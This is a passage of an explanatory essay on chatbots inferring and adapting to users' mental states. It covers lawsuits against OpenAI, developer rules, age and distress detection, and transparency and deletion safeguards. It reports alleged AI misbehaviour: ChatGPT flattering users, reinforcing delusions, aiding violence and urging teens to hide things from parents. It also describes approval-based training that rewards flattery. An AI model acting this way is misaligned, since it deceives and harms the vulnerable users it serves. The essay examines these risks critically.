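State attorneys general have also used general consumer protection law. On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI. The states allege the company designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it more, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). They say ChatGPT abused this trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping users plan violence,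 as *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT encouraged teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discouraged them from sharing it with their parents.

OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other products lack, including parental controls and break reminders. It conceded that no system can be perfect and said it wants to work with states on industry-wide rules. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the alleged incidents may date from before August, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. But a week before the suits, the watchdog Common Sense Media said some of that version's protections don't work as intended and urged OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until it has a safe product for teenagers.

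The states' allegations are more about ChatGPT expressing empathy than about it inferring users' mental states. To win, the states don't have to prove that ChatGPT worked out which users were vulnerable, because their central claim is that OpenAI misled consumers about safety. Such a claim doesn't require them to define manipulation, but a company could answer it partly by changing what it tells customers. The states therefore also want courts to order changes to ChatGPT itself, along with penalties and damages.

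An earlier investigation may reveal more about how the system treats individual users. In June 2026, New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on behalf of 42 states for records on how the company keeps users engaged and handles health data, and how ChatGPT treats minors and older people, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. The subpoena also covers sycophancy. OpenAI told Bloomberg Law that it was cooperating.

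### What do developers' own rules say?

OpenAI and Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, publish documents that describe how their models should behave. Under the December 2025 version of OpenAI's document, the Model Spec, a model may adapt its tone and sympathise with a user's reasons for a belief, but it should not change the facts in an answer to suit the user's opinion. Models should also avoid flattery and should not encourage users to become isolated or emotionally reliant on them.

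Under the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, the model should consider users' long-term wellbeing as well as their immediate requests. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Somebody who wants working code may be happy not to learn programming, unless they have said they want to learn. The document rules out influence that exploits psychological weaknesses or bypasses a person's judgement. Businesses that build products on Claude may not direct it to manipulate users against their interests, for instance by creating false urgency. If the car dealer's chatbot ran on Claude, it should refuse to press the tired buyer in that way, even where the law would allow it.

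Such rules set out a company's aims but don't show how its models behave. OpenAI published a partial test of this in October 2025. On a set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, an updated GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted 91 per cent of the time, up from 77 per cent for the previous version. On conversations that involved emotional reliance, the figure rose from 50 to 97 per cent. OpenAI chose the conversations and wrote the standard, and the clinicians it consulted agreed with one another on only 71 to 77 per cent of the replies they judged. The test also didn't measure whether a model uses a person's tiredness or confusion against them.

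### Inferring age and distress

Chatbots already make some inferences about their users. In January 2026, OpenAI began estimating whether ChatGPT users are under 18 from signals such as the account's age, the times of day it is active and the user's stated age. Users classed as minors get a more restricted version, and adults classed as minors by mistake can lift the restrictions by verifying their age, for example with a selfie. The Wall Street Journal later reported that the system had at one point classed about 12 per cent of minors as adults. A stricter threshold would catch more minors but also restrict more adults, who would have to provide more personal data to correct the error.

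Distress is rarer, so false alarms are more of a problem. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 per cent of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Suppose a detector recognises 90 per cent of these users and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else (both rates are invented). Among 100,000 users, it would flag 135 of the 150 who showed these signs and about 1,000 others, so only about 12 per cent of its warnings would be correct.

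Whether wrongly flagging users is acceptable depends on what the system does next. Showing a helpline number to 1,000 people who don't need it does them little harm, but calling the police to their homes could do serious harm. A system can therefore act on a weak estimate if the action is mild and easy to ignore, but it should need much stronger evidence for anything that restricts or exposes the user.

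### Letting people inspect and correct the estimate

A dashboard that shows users what the system has inferred about them would make hidden influence harder. Participants in a small experiment liked the one that Chen and colleagues built, but the experiment did not measure manipulation or the quality of users' decisions.

Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, tested a display of the chatbot's personality rather than the user's. Participants wrote instructions for an emotional-support chatbot, and the display predicted how empathic, sycophantic or toxic it would be. For each trait, the researchers had a small language model answer questions while showing the trait and while showing its opposite. They averaged the activations for each set of replies and subtracted one average from the other, which gave a direction for the trait:

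*v* = *a*₊ − *a*₋

The display's prediction depended on how far the activations at the end of a participant's instructions pointed along *v*. Participants' expectations differed from these predictions for 11 of the 15 traits the researchers could analyse. People who saw the display trusted the chatbot more than those who had no display, but the two groups did not revise their instructions differently.

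A user-model dashboard that similarly increases trust without changing what people do could make a manipulative system more effective. Karny and colleagues also treated the activations as the correct answer, so some of the participants' apparent misjudgements may have been errors in the display. A user's dashboard could contain similar errors, or could show one estimate while the model's replies depend on another.

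Letting users correct a system's estimates of their mental states has its own drawbacks. It takes effort, which an overloaded user can't spare. Users can delete an accurate estimate because they dislike it, and those whose reasoning is biased are especially likely to think the system is mistaken. Anyone else with access to the account, such as a partner or employer, might also see the estimates.

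People also behave differently when they know they are being assessed. In experiments published in 2025, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse found that people who believed an AI was assessing them presented themselves as more analytical and less intuitive. Similarly, a pupil who knows that a tutor tracks confusion may stop admitting to it, or may feign it to get easier problems. The European Commission says that continuous monitoring through wearable devices may increase stress at work. Openly displaying the estimates could therefore make them less accurate, but assessing people secretly would be much worse. Designers can reduce the incentive to pretend by keeping the estimates from teachers, employers and anyone else who grades or pays the user.

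### Asking first, deleting afterwards

A chatbot can also ask before it adapts: "Would you like just the main comparison, or the tax rules as well?" The user then knows that a shorter version exists and what it leaves out. This makes the adaptation mostly open and avoids labelling the user. The evidence for this approach is indirect, and each question takes the user some effort, which is wasted if the question doesn't address the user's actual problem. Asking can also be manipulative if the wording favours one answer, as in "Shall I spare you the boring details?"

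Deleting an estimate after use limits what a company can do with it later. A chatbot needs the estimate that the saver is overloaded while it writes the next reply, but a seller could use a record of when the saver is usually overloaded to time an offer. The studies that linked memory to sycophancy provide some support for deletion, although they tested memory in general, not the deletion of passing states. Deletion makes users repeat themselves, especially about stable facts such as a need for large print, which a system can keep with their permission.

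Deletion also destroys evidence. Adler could analyse how ChatGPT had reinforced Allan Brooks's delusions only because the transcripts still existed, and a regulator who suspects that a seller targets tired customers needs to know what the system inferred about them. One compromise is to delete the estimate from the user's profile but keep it for a limited time in a log that the user and auditors can read and the sales and training teams cannot. A leak of that log would still expose the information that deletion was meant to protect.

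### Measuring what people think later

Training on users' immediate approval gives a system an incentive to flatter them, and none of these safeguards removes it. A developer could instead ask people a month later whether the advice still seems right, and check the outcome where possible. A useful follow-up with the pension saver would test whether they know that the payments continue for life before asking how satisfied they are.

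Delayed feedback is slow and expensive to collect, and the people who answer may differ from those who don't. Users' later judgements can also be misleading, because someone who has signed an irreversible contract has a reason to believe they chose well. Developers can partly reduce these problems by randomly assigning some users to a plainer version of the chatbot and comparing objective results, such as cancelled purchases or scores on a delayed test.

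Following up with users also conflicts with deleting records, since a company has to link the later answer to the earlier conversation. It could keep only a random code for which version of the reply the user received, and contact only people who have agreed to it. With enough volunteers, the company would learn whether an adaptation helped without keeping a record of who had been confused or tired.
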